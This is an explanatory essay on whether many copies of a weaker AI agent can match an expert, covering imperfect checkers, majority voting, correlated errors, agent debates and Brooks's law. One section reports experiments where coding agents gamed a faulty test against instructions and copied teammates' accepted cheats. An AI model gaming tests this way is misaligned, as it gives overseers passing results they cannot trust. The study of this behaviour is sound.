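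A cheap model given three to thirty attempts can now match one attempt by a much more expensive model on some programming work, if it already solves a fair share of the tasks and a good checker is available. The stronger model also improves with more attempts. GLM-5.2, the stronger model in the command-line tests, went from 72.8% to 92.0% with 32 attempts. These studies compare models with each other, so they don't show how many attempts would match a human expert.

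### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and a checker passes every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones. About 72% of accepted answers are right, however many attempts the copies make.

Iyengar gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the user takes one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is

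(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

In the example, a is 0.05 and s is 0.069. The next table compares the result with coverage.

| Attempts | At least one answer is right | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 28% |

The answers that the same checker accepts are less reliable when fewer attempts are right. If 1% of attempts are right, 34% of accepted answers are right, and if 0.1% are right, 5% of accepted answers are. At the hospital, where 2% of proposed repairs are correct, a checker would have to pass fewer than one in 440 wrong repairs for accepted repairs to be correct as often as the engineer's.

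Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect in a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models of varying strength write short programs for two standard sets of tasks, with the original tests as the checker. They then used much more thorough tests to find out which accepted programs worked. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

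Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For several models, the share of passing programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt and no checker, so those models could not have caught up through any number of attempts.

Extra attempts can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. In the example with 50 right and 19 wrong answers, using the accepted answers does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong one is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a right one. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and after that a growing share of the programs that passed were wrong. When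 wrong programs were harmful enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

These experiments used short programming exercises. The result depends on the quality of the tests, and perfect tests would remove the limit. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why wrong answers built up much faster with some models than with others.

Iyengar later repeated part of the analysis with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite pattern. On one of the two sets of tasks, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weakest model but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because a strong model makes few mistakes but its mistakes are harder to spot. If, for example, the strong model is right 85% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 95% of the strong model's accepted programs would work, compared with 88% of the weak model's. A user who switches to a better model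 should therefore measure the checker's error rate again.

Checking every answer twice may help little, because checkers often make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, two checks would pass only 0.04% of wrong answers, and accepted answers in the example would be right 99% of the time. But Iyengar looked at eight AI models judging answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, although it raised success on a set of difficult science questions by up to 4.8 percentage points.

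Copies are also poor judges of their own work. Suvarna and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, make 32 attempts at each of the easier command-line tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 85% of the tasks, but when the model picked the attempt it thought best, it picked a successful one on only 54%. GLM-5.2, picking from the same attempts, chose a successful one on 65%. On one task, the small model judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. Without an outside checker, the small model did worse with 32 attempts than GLM-5.2 did with one.

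Copies do better when they write and run their own tests, but outside tests help more. In experiments by Galanti and colleagues, the small model had a 46% success rate on the library-based tasks with one attempt. With fifty attempts, the rate rose to 54% when the model wrote its own tests and 68% with outside tests. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the model's own tests, so those results could not be used to tell them apart.

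Even professional tests can miss a lot if they check only parts of a system. Williams and colleagues tested both separate components and the whole running system. On 19 tasks that had whole-system tests, 69% of the agents' changes passed all the other tests, but only 46% passed every test. If a firm had skipped the whole-system tests, about a third of the changes it accepted would not have worked.

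Checkers can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected at least one solution known to be correct, often because the tests allowed only one of several valid outputs. If a checker never passes wrong answers, rejecting some right ones only means the copies need more attempts. If it passes some wrong ones, the accepted answers also become less reliable. In the example above, a checker that rejects half the right answers lowers the figure from 72% to 57%.

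### The cost of checking compared with the cost of doing

Let g be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and E the cost of having an expert do the job. With a perfect checker, the copies need 1/p attempts on average, so a right answer costs (g + v)/p. This is less than E only if

v < pE − g.

The worse the agent is, the cheaper each check has to be. At the hospital, p is 2%, an attempt costs $1 and the engineer costs $1,000 a day, so a check can cost at most $19, or about nine minutes of the engineer's time. If the engineer needs ten minutes to review each proposed repair, finding a good one among the copies' work costs slightly more than having the engineer repair the fault.

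An automatic test takes almost no effort to run on each attempt, but somebody has to build it first. Williams and colleagues started with 786 records of past work on the software, turned them into 156 candidate tasks and kept 53. They tried to get bad solutions past the tests, and had to change the tests for 27 candidates.

The table below shows how checking differs between kinds of work.

| Work | How to check it | Main weakness | Cost of each check |
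|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the factors of a large number | Multiply them | None | Almost nothing |
| Writing a mathematical proof in a formal language | Run a proof checker | The formal statement may not say what its author meant | Low |
| Making a timetable that obeys fixed rules | Run a program that tests each rule | Somebody may have left out a rule | Low |
| Writing software | Run tests | Tests miss some mistakes | Low once the tests exist |
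| Answering exam questions in science | Ask another AI model | It may make the same mistakes | About the same as an attempt |
| Repairing a fault that appears every few weeks | Install the repair and wait | A good result may be luck | Weeks of waiting |
| Choosing a research direction | Ask experts, or wait for results | Experts disagree | High |

The first few rows explain why many of the best results with large numbers of attempts come from machine-checked proofs and from searches for mathematical objects whose properties a program can compute. People can sometimes move a job up the table. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematical problems into a formal language, so that a proof checker can verify the answers. Someone still has to check that the translation is faithful, but only once per problem, however many proofs the copies attempt.

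## Voting, averaging and discussion when answers cannot be checked

If the hospital has no test for its booking fault, it can still combine the copies' proposals by installing the most common one, averaging them when the answer is a number, or letting the copies discuss the problem until they agree. These methods can make a group of people more accurate than most of its members. They help copies of one model much less, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

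### Condorcet's jury theorem and Galton's ox

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the case for voting in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each of its N members independently picks the right option with probability p. If N is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2,

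where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of N. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right decision 65% of the time. Eleven such voters reach it 75% of the time, and 101 reach it about 98% of the time. The effect reverses when voters are more often wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and the group would do better to ask one member.

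With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of copies propose the right repair and the rest are spread across dozens of wrong ones, the right repair wins easily. But only 2% of the copies at the hospital are right, so the right repair gets about 20 votes out of 1,000 and loses if any wrong repair gets more. Copies that misunderstand a fault may well misunderstand it in the same way, so a wrong repair could get hundreds of votes.

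The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a family of such results, which differ in the kind of choice, the voting rule and the assumptions about voters. Most of them need voters who are both competent and independent. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two requirements are in tension. For example, studying the same evidence makes jurors more competent, but they will all go wrong together if that evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified assumptions, but they defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

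The best-known example of combining estimates comes from the English scientist Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 on fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median (the middle guess) was within 0.8% of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, each for their own reasons, so their errors largely cancelled out. Copies of one model tend to share the same errors, which do not cancel out however many copies are used.

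### Error correlation and the effective number of copies

The error correlation, ρ, measures how far copies tend to be wrong on the same problems. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If N estimates each have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With independent errors it would be σ²/N, so the correlated copies carry as much information as

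N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is the effective number of copies. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood may give similar answers and so tell the researcher less than their number suggests.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 copies count as | 100 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
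| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, a hundred copies count as about five independent ones, and so would a million. As a rough guide, a majority vote among five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 such voters.

Copies can have correlated errors without ever communicating. If p̄ is the average over all problems of p_k, the chance that one copy solves problem k, the correlation between copies that work separately is

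ρ = Var(p_k) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

The correlation between copies' errors is high when a model finds some problems easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time on six in ten of them and 10% of the time on the rest. One copy is right 58% of the time. Condorcet's formula would predict that a majority vote of 101 copies is right about 95% of the time, but it is right only about 60% of the time. The copies almost always win the vote on the easier questions and almost always lose it on the others. Adding more copies only makes the group more likely to pick the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not that answer is right.

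Extra attempts can still help when a checker is available, even if the effective number is low. For each question in this example, at least one of the 101 copies will almost certainly give the right answer. The effective number describes how much copies add to an average or a vote, where the common errors outweigh the occasional right answer.

### What voting and averaging add in practice

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured these effects with 13 open-weight models, testing each in teams of up to thirty copies. Five of the tests, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and science questions, had answers that were either right or wrong. The table shows averages over the models. The last column compares thirty copies with two because two copies can only agree or tie, so their vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

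| Test | One copy is right | At least one of 30 is right | Gain from voting with 30 copies instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 34.3% | 54.4% | 0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 1.0 points |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard (knowledge in many subjects) | 52.4% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points |

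Coverage rose by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting captured almost none of the gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted the result of a vote from how often each answer appeared among a model's separate attempts, with an average error of about half a point. This is strong evidence that the votes converge on the most common answer.

These models are small (3 to 20 billion weights) and were told to answer before reasoning, but two of them reasoned first anyway. Their errors were less correlated (ρ = 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others), and voting among thirty copies instead of using one raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Voting is therefore likely to help models that reason first more than the table suggests. It can also be worthwhile on tiny steps, where the most common answer is almost always right.

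Raising one model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its choice of words is) made the copies' errors less correlated and raised coverage, but it did not make the votes more accurate. The added variety was mostly different wrong answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own twice. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of five-copy teams from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was nearly the same whether each copy read answers from one other copy (26.5 points) or from 29 (26.6 points), so it probably came from the chance to think again. The experiment did not test copies revising alone, but giving a single copy five times as many tokens raised its score by 12.4 points. After revising, teams of thirty were less accurate than teams of five for six of the 13 models and more accurate for three.

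Averaging did little better than voting. The researchers used Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high is off by one order of magnitude. Single copies came within one order of magnitude of the correct answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of thirty copies' estimates did so 33.4% of the time. At least one of the thirty estimates was that close on 57.3% of problems, but averaging can't identify the best estimate.

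Averaging copies of one model removes little of the error because each model has its own bias on each problem. This bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging could remove at most 13%, however many copies took part. More than a quarter of the problems had doubtful reference answers, but the bias still made up 82% when those problems were excluded.

### Experts against crowds in estimates and forecasts

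These figures imply a limit on how good an expert the copies can match. If bias makes up 87% of the mean squared error, averaging the answers of even infinitely many copies leaves a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) that is √0.87, or 93%, of a single copy's. The copies therefore cannot match an expert whose typical error is 10% smaller than one copy's. The limit applies to these models and problems, but anyone can calculate it for another job by asking a model each question several times and comparing its answers with the truth.

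A human crowd can match a much better expert if its members' errors are independent. Suppose people forecast what percentage of patients will miss their appointments next month. Ordinary forecasters are typically off by 20 points and an expert by five. Averaging 16 independent ordinary forecasts would match the expert, since 20/√16 = 5. But if all the ordinary forecasters share a bias of six points, averaging any number of their forecasts won't match the expert, because the bias remains in the average.

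The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Part of the score is luck that nobody can remove, and the rest is the squared error of the forecaster's probability. Fortuna and Bertalanič classify both the Fermi problems and ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict future events, as compensatory tasks. Their experiments cover only the Fermi problems, so they don't measure how much bias copies share when forecasting.

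People in a forecasting crowd also have different information. The hospital can give its copies some of this advantage by having each read different documents, but they will still tend to interpret what they read in the same way.

### Whether mixed teams escape the limit

Another way to reduce shared errors is to use models from different developers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a rule that would show when this pays off. They assumed that correlation between team members depends on team size as cN^(−β), where c and β are constants for a given model, task and way of working together. The effective number of copies divided by the actual number is then

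R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

If β is 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number grows without limit, but increasingly slowly relative to team size. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to team size. The curve fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and condition tested. Results from trials with two, three and five copies predicted the effective number for teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model family, so a firm may be able to spot the limit before paying for a large team.

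Their main measure of the effective number depends on how varied the answers are, so it also falls when copies agree on the right answer. One model answered 87% of MMLU-Hard questions correctly by itself, and five copies had an effective number of 1.02 after a debate. We can learn little about the model's errors from this result, because it made few.

When copies of a model with seven billion weights debated with each other, β was close to 0 and the limit was between 1.2 and 1.8 effective copies on all three tests. On GSM-Hard, thirty copies that each revised their own answer without seeing the others' were equivalent to about six effective copies, while thirty that debated were equivalent to about 1.8. Debating took far more computation and didn't make the teams clearly more accurate. Single copies got about 10% of these problems right, and teams got 26 to 28% right whether they debated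 or corrected themselves. Copies that read answers to unrelated problems, as a placebo, gave about the same variety of answers as copies that corrected themselves.

Having each copy read more of the others per round has roughly the same effect as running more rounds. If each contact removes a fraction α of the remaining disagreement, a fraction (1 − α)^(kt) is left after each copy reads k others per round for t rounds. In the experiments, reading two others for three rounds produced about as much agreement as reading one other for six. Limiting each copy to a few contacts per round therefore slows the loss of variety but does not prevent it in a long discussion.

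The paper's detailed results show that mixing different models raises the hard limit but does not remove it, although its summary says that mixed teams escape the limit. A team drawn equally from three model families had limits of about 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8 effective copies on the three tests, compared with 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 for the single model, and β stayed close to 0.

Mixing different models also affects voting and averaging differently. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, the mix of five models that worked best together answered 83.2% of questions correctly by majority vote. This was 22 percentage points above its average member but below its strongest, which scored 86.8% alone. On the Fermi problems, a mix of five models from different developers had an error 26% smaller than its average member's and beat its best member. The models' biases partly cancelled out, although all the models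 tested erred in the same direction on almost a third of the problems. A mixed team is therefore worth considering for estimates, but a firm that needs right-or-wrong answers may do better with its strongest model alone.

### Hong and Page's case for diversity

In a 2004 paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim for variety, that "diversity trumps ability." They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver was a program with three step sizes between 1 and 20. It looked ahead by each step size in turn, moved whenever the value there was higher, and stopped when none of the three steps led to a higher value. A group worked as a relay, with each member starting where another had stopped. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers did better than a group of the ten best individual solvers.

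Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group of solvers will always find the highest value, while a large enough group of top performers will sometimes get stuck. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that for every position except the best, some solver in the pool can make progress, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. It also assumes that a solver gains nothing by starting again from where it stopped, so many copies of it do no better than one. The random group succeeds because it contains every kind of solver, whereas the group of top performers consists entirely of copies of the best solver.

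In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply to hiring, contrary to Page's suggestion, because its proof needs an unlimited supply of copies. With six kinds of solver, for instance, the proof might compare fifty chosen at random with the best fifty out of 10,000, and nearly all of the 10,000 would have to be duplicates. Thompson points out that ten copies of one house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall.

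Thompson also reproduced the simulation and attributed the result to randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the positions where their lists of step sizes differed. Groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

This last objection relies on a poor measure of variety. The measure gives its highest rating to the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2, although two solvers with the same step sizes get stuck in the same places. Three of the ten best solvers in Thompson's example have the step sizes 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Those ten solvers have only ten different step sizes among them, while the ten random ones have 19. A relay can stop only where none of its step sizes leads to a higher value, so the random group is less likely to get stuck. Variety in where the solvers get stuck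 does seem to explain the result.

A defender can also say that unlimited copies, which make no sense for job applicants, are normal for AI agents. Real copies are more useful than those in Hong and Page's simulation because they can divide up the work and make different random choices. But the simulation doesn't show that varied mediocre solvers can match an expert, because its "high-ability" group was only slightly less limited than the rest. As Thompson notes, a solver that checked every position would always find the highest value.

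### When one member of the team knows more

Discussion could in principle do better than a vote, because a member who knows the answer can explain it to the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four AI agents exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the reasoning behind NASA's ranking, and let the team discuss for four rounds.

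The teams made much larger errors than the expert alone, even when told who the expert was. Their error was 82% larger on the Moon exercise, 59% larger on a similar exercise about a yacht fire, and 74% larger on one about choosing a student president. Naming the expert made little difference on the two survival exercises. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is. Teams of eight agents fell further behind the expert than teams of two or four.

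In the transcripts, non-expert agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. On the Moon exercise, for example, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, but another agent still suggested moving it up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, while teams that deferred to the expert tended to do better. These are correlations. The agents also ran on fairly weak models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini), and stronger ones may defer more readily. Compromise also has an advantage, since an agent told to sabotage the team had little effect on the team's ranking.

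Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different, mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Their headline result is that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1% short of an ideal that counts a question as solved whenever at least one member can solve it. Nobody told these teams who the expert was, although Pappu and colleagues write in their conclusion that the teams were told. Teams that did learn which member was most expert on each question fell 3.7 to 24% short of the ideal and beat the best single model on four of the five tests, for instance by 60% to 52% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. In practice, nobody knows in advance which model is most expert on a particular question, so a real team is more likely to resemble the uninformed teams, which did about as well as the best single model or worse.

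If an engineer is available, the hospital should therefore let the engineer read the copies' arguments and decide, rather than join them as an equal member of the group.

### Why larger discussions can do worse

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had between one and eight copies of a model take turns in a group chat, then had one copy write the answer. Adding copies didn't help models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Models with 70 or 72 billion tended to improve at first and then get worse as copies were added. On abstract algebra, one of these larger models was right 61% of the time with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues had padded the shorter chats with filler text, so the decline wasn't simply due to a longer chat. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the difference between four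 and eight copies is only four answers out of 51.

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, studied a case where copies have a good reason to talk, because each has different evidence. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group has to identify the country. In the main experiment, GPT-4o agents exchanged messages in pairs. Average accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Small groups sometimes agreed on the wrong country, while large groups more often split between the right country and a plausible rival, as one group of 64 did between France and Peru.

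Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a simple mathematical model. Some pieces of the flag clearly point to the right country, some seem to point to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents whose piece points to either country keep their opinion, and the others copy what they hear. As with repeated attempts, the chance that nobody gets a particular kind of piece shrinks as the group grows. With one set of values they used, about 29% of pieces favour the right country and 16% a rival. A group of four then has a 25% chance of having no member with evidence for the right country, and a 50% chance of having none with evidence for the rival. A group of 64 will almost certainly include agents on both sides that keep their opinion whatever they hear.

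They chose these values to resemble the experiments, so the agreement isn't an independent test. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary for NTT Research, where Tanaka works, Shaw stresses that the peak at 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. Pavlova and Tanaka also warn against drawing conclusions about real systems from such a simple game.

How the agents communicated made a large difference. When eight agents could all see each other's current answers, the best teams combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which had similar accuracy alone but made different mistakes. When a manager agent that saw no part of the flag chose the answer from the other agents' reports, accuracy was 57% with GPT-5.4 as manager and around 48% with GPT-4o. A group of mediocre observers can therefore gain from one better judge, which may cost much less than upgrading all of them.

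### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents who can see each other's work may also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could pass that test only by writing code that produced the wrong answer it expected, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

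In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

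This is probably partly because the record showed agents how to pass a test that no program could pass without cheating. Cheating might spread less where honest work can also succeed. Some agents also seem to have thought that cheating was allowed if the resulting code was accepted. Just telling lone agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one that always cheated, and let each agent see unlabelled code from six others. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams with one planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the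 record showed that a cheat had been accepted. Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

When copies share their work, a firm's automatic tests can become less reliable. If one copy finds a way to pass the tests with wrong answers and the others can see it, most of the answers that pass may soon be wrong. Copies that work separately can't learn the trick from each other, but each may still discover it independently.

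### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team chose each move by vote, with about a day per turn. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters.

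The team that faced Kasparov relied on much more than votes. The organisers appointed four strong young players to recommend moves, and anyone could post analysis on a forum. Some participants used chess computers, and a group of Russian grandmasters published suggestions. One of the appointed analysts, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, collected suggestions and refutations from the forum in a growing tree of possible continuations. The tree saved people from repeating each other's work and let them see why a move was good. Even players much stronger than Krush sent her their ideas.

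Voters mostly followed this analysis. On the tenth move, Krush found an idea that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it won 53% of the vote. On the eighteenth, the other three analysts recommended the same move, but voters preferred Krush's choice, which a Russian grandmaster had found, by 43% to 35%. The team played her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

This group of unequal players found its best ideas and acted on them, which Pappu and colleagues' agents failed to do. That is easier in chess than in many jobs, because a player can often refute a bad move by showing the reply. A thousand copies of a mediocre chess program could build the same kind of tree, but none of them would be a grandmaster, and adding more copies would not correct a misjudgment they all shared.

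## Adding people to software projects

People voting on a chess move all consider the same position, so they have no work to divide. In a large software project, many people write different parts at the same time, and the parts have to work together. Software managers have argued for fifty years about how much adding people helps.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers. Over 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which contains the best-known rule about software teams: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

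The title of Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* refers to the habit of measuring a job in person-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks describes four cases. On perfectly divisible work, such as picking cotton, twice as many workers finish in half the time. On indivisible work, such as bearing a child, extra workers make no difference. Some work can be divided but requires workers to learn the job and talk to each other, so extra workers still help, but doubling them doesn't halve the time. If every part affects many others, talking can take more time than dividing the work saves, so extra workers delay the job. Brooks thought most software work was like this.

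The effort of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The effort of communication grows faster, because if each of n people has to coordinate with all the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, fifty form 1,225, and a thousand form 499,500.

Brooks gives an example in which three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months remain and the three will finish a month late. Suppose the manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only two people make progress in the third month, which leaves seven person-months for a team of five.

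On those figures alone, the team would finish after 4.4 months, sooner than without the newcomers. Brooks concludes that the project will be just as late as without them because the manager also has to divide the work again, some finished work is wasted and testing takes longer. To make the project that late, these effects would have to add three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate, and Brooks gives no figure for them.

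### The surgical team and unity of design

Many managers told Brooks they would rather have a few first-class people than hundreds of mediocre ones. He agreed, but calculated that such a team would be too slow for the largest systems. Suppose that ten people are each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that their small team gains another factor of seven by communicating less. If mediocre programmers had needed 5,000 person-years for OS/360, these ten would still need about ten years.

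Brooks's remedy was a proposal by the software engineer Harlan Mills to organise programmers into ten-person teams modelled on surgical teams. One excellent programmer, the "surgeon", designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A less experienced "copilot" knows all the code, questions the design and can take over if necessary. The other eight are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. In a project with 200 people, only the twenty surgeons then need to agree on the design, which reduces the number of pairs from 19,900 to 190. Brooks mentions one small trial that went extremely well, but this is thin evidence for the arrangement.

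The surgical team also protects what Brooks calls conceptual integrity, meaning that all parts of a product follow the same set of ideas. He considered this the most important goal in design because it makes a system easy to use. He thought it required one mind, or a few that agree, and he would leave out even good ideas that didn't fit the rest. According to the lecture notes *20th Anniversary Reflections* (Anderson, 2000), Brooks was "more convinced than ever" of this two decades later.

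The book also offers a rough comparison between a few experts and a crowd. The manager of ten good designers said they could write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager offered 150 programmers, who would otherwise have been idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks chose the 150. They finished three months late, taking the ten months the designers had asked for, and the quality was much lower. Brooks estimated that the lack of a unified design added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and nobody knows whether the ten designers would have finished in ten months.

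### Evidence on the law

Brooks meant the law as a very rough approximation. He introduced it with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and twenty years later he called it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth".

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, accepts that every project reaches a point where adding people does harm, but argues that this point comes later than Brooks claimed. When a project adds people and finishes late, managers blame the newcomers, but the original estimate may have been unrealistic. McConnell cites a survey in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120%. A manager who thinks a project is three weeks from completion may have six months left, which is plenty of time for newcomers to become useful. McConnell also finds the month of training in Brooks's example absurd, since three people could hardly have done enough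 work in two months to take a month to explain.

Researchers can study this by simulation, without running the same project twice. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) built a detailed model of how a software project hires and uses staff, and applied it to a real project. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, also by Abdel-Hamid, used such a model to vary how often people left, how quickly the project replaced them and how quickly newcomers became productive. These three rates could add as much as 40 to 60% to the project's cost and duration. The result depends on the model's assumptions about training and communication, so it shows how large their effects could be, not how large they are in most projects.

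According to a SuperSummary study guide, the 1995 edition of Brooks's book includes later analysis with the weaker conclusion that adding people always makes a project more expensive but doesn't always make it later. That difference matters for copies of an AI agent, which may be cheap. For example, a hospital that needs its new booking software by a fixed date might gladly pay for some wasted work to meet that date.

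### Team size in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep public records of every change to their code. Researchers have used these records to compare teams of different sizes, with contradictory results.

In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014), Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi studied 164 projects, counting the developers who contributed in each five-day period and the changes they made. On average, the number of changes grew in proportion to the number of developers raised to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many changes. This more-than-proportional gain was smaller in large groups. Maillart and Sornette wrote in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that it mostly disappeared above 30 to 50 active developers.

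Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. One change may prompt others, as when someone fixes a fault they find in a colleague's code. Or a few people may do so much of the work that the total depends on whether one of them is present, which is more likely in a larger group. Copies of a mediocre agent could benefit from prompting each other, but adding more copies won't add an exceptionally productive member. Group size may not cause all of the gain, though, because a busy week before a release brings in more developers and makes each of them work harder.

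Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found losses instead. They studied 58 projects with more than fifty developers, and counted anyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member. By Maillart and Sornette's account, changes per member scaled with team size to the power −0.75, so doubling the team raised total output by only 19%. But output per person active in a given week fell by only about 15% when the team doubled. Much of the apparent loss came from members who did nothing that week, which is common among volunteers but easy to avoid with copies of an AI agent.

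Each group thought differing project sizes might explain the disagreement. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying both methods to both sets of projects, and also looked for biases in the methods. Sornette's team had kept only periods with a statistically significant trend, which removed many of the weakest trends. Scholtes's team had included each project's first days, when one or two people often upload a lot of code written earlier and so look extremely productive. The table shows how many projects had output growing faster than team size.

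| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's method without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
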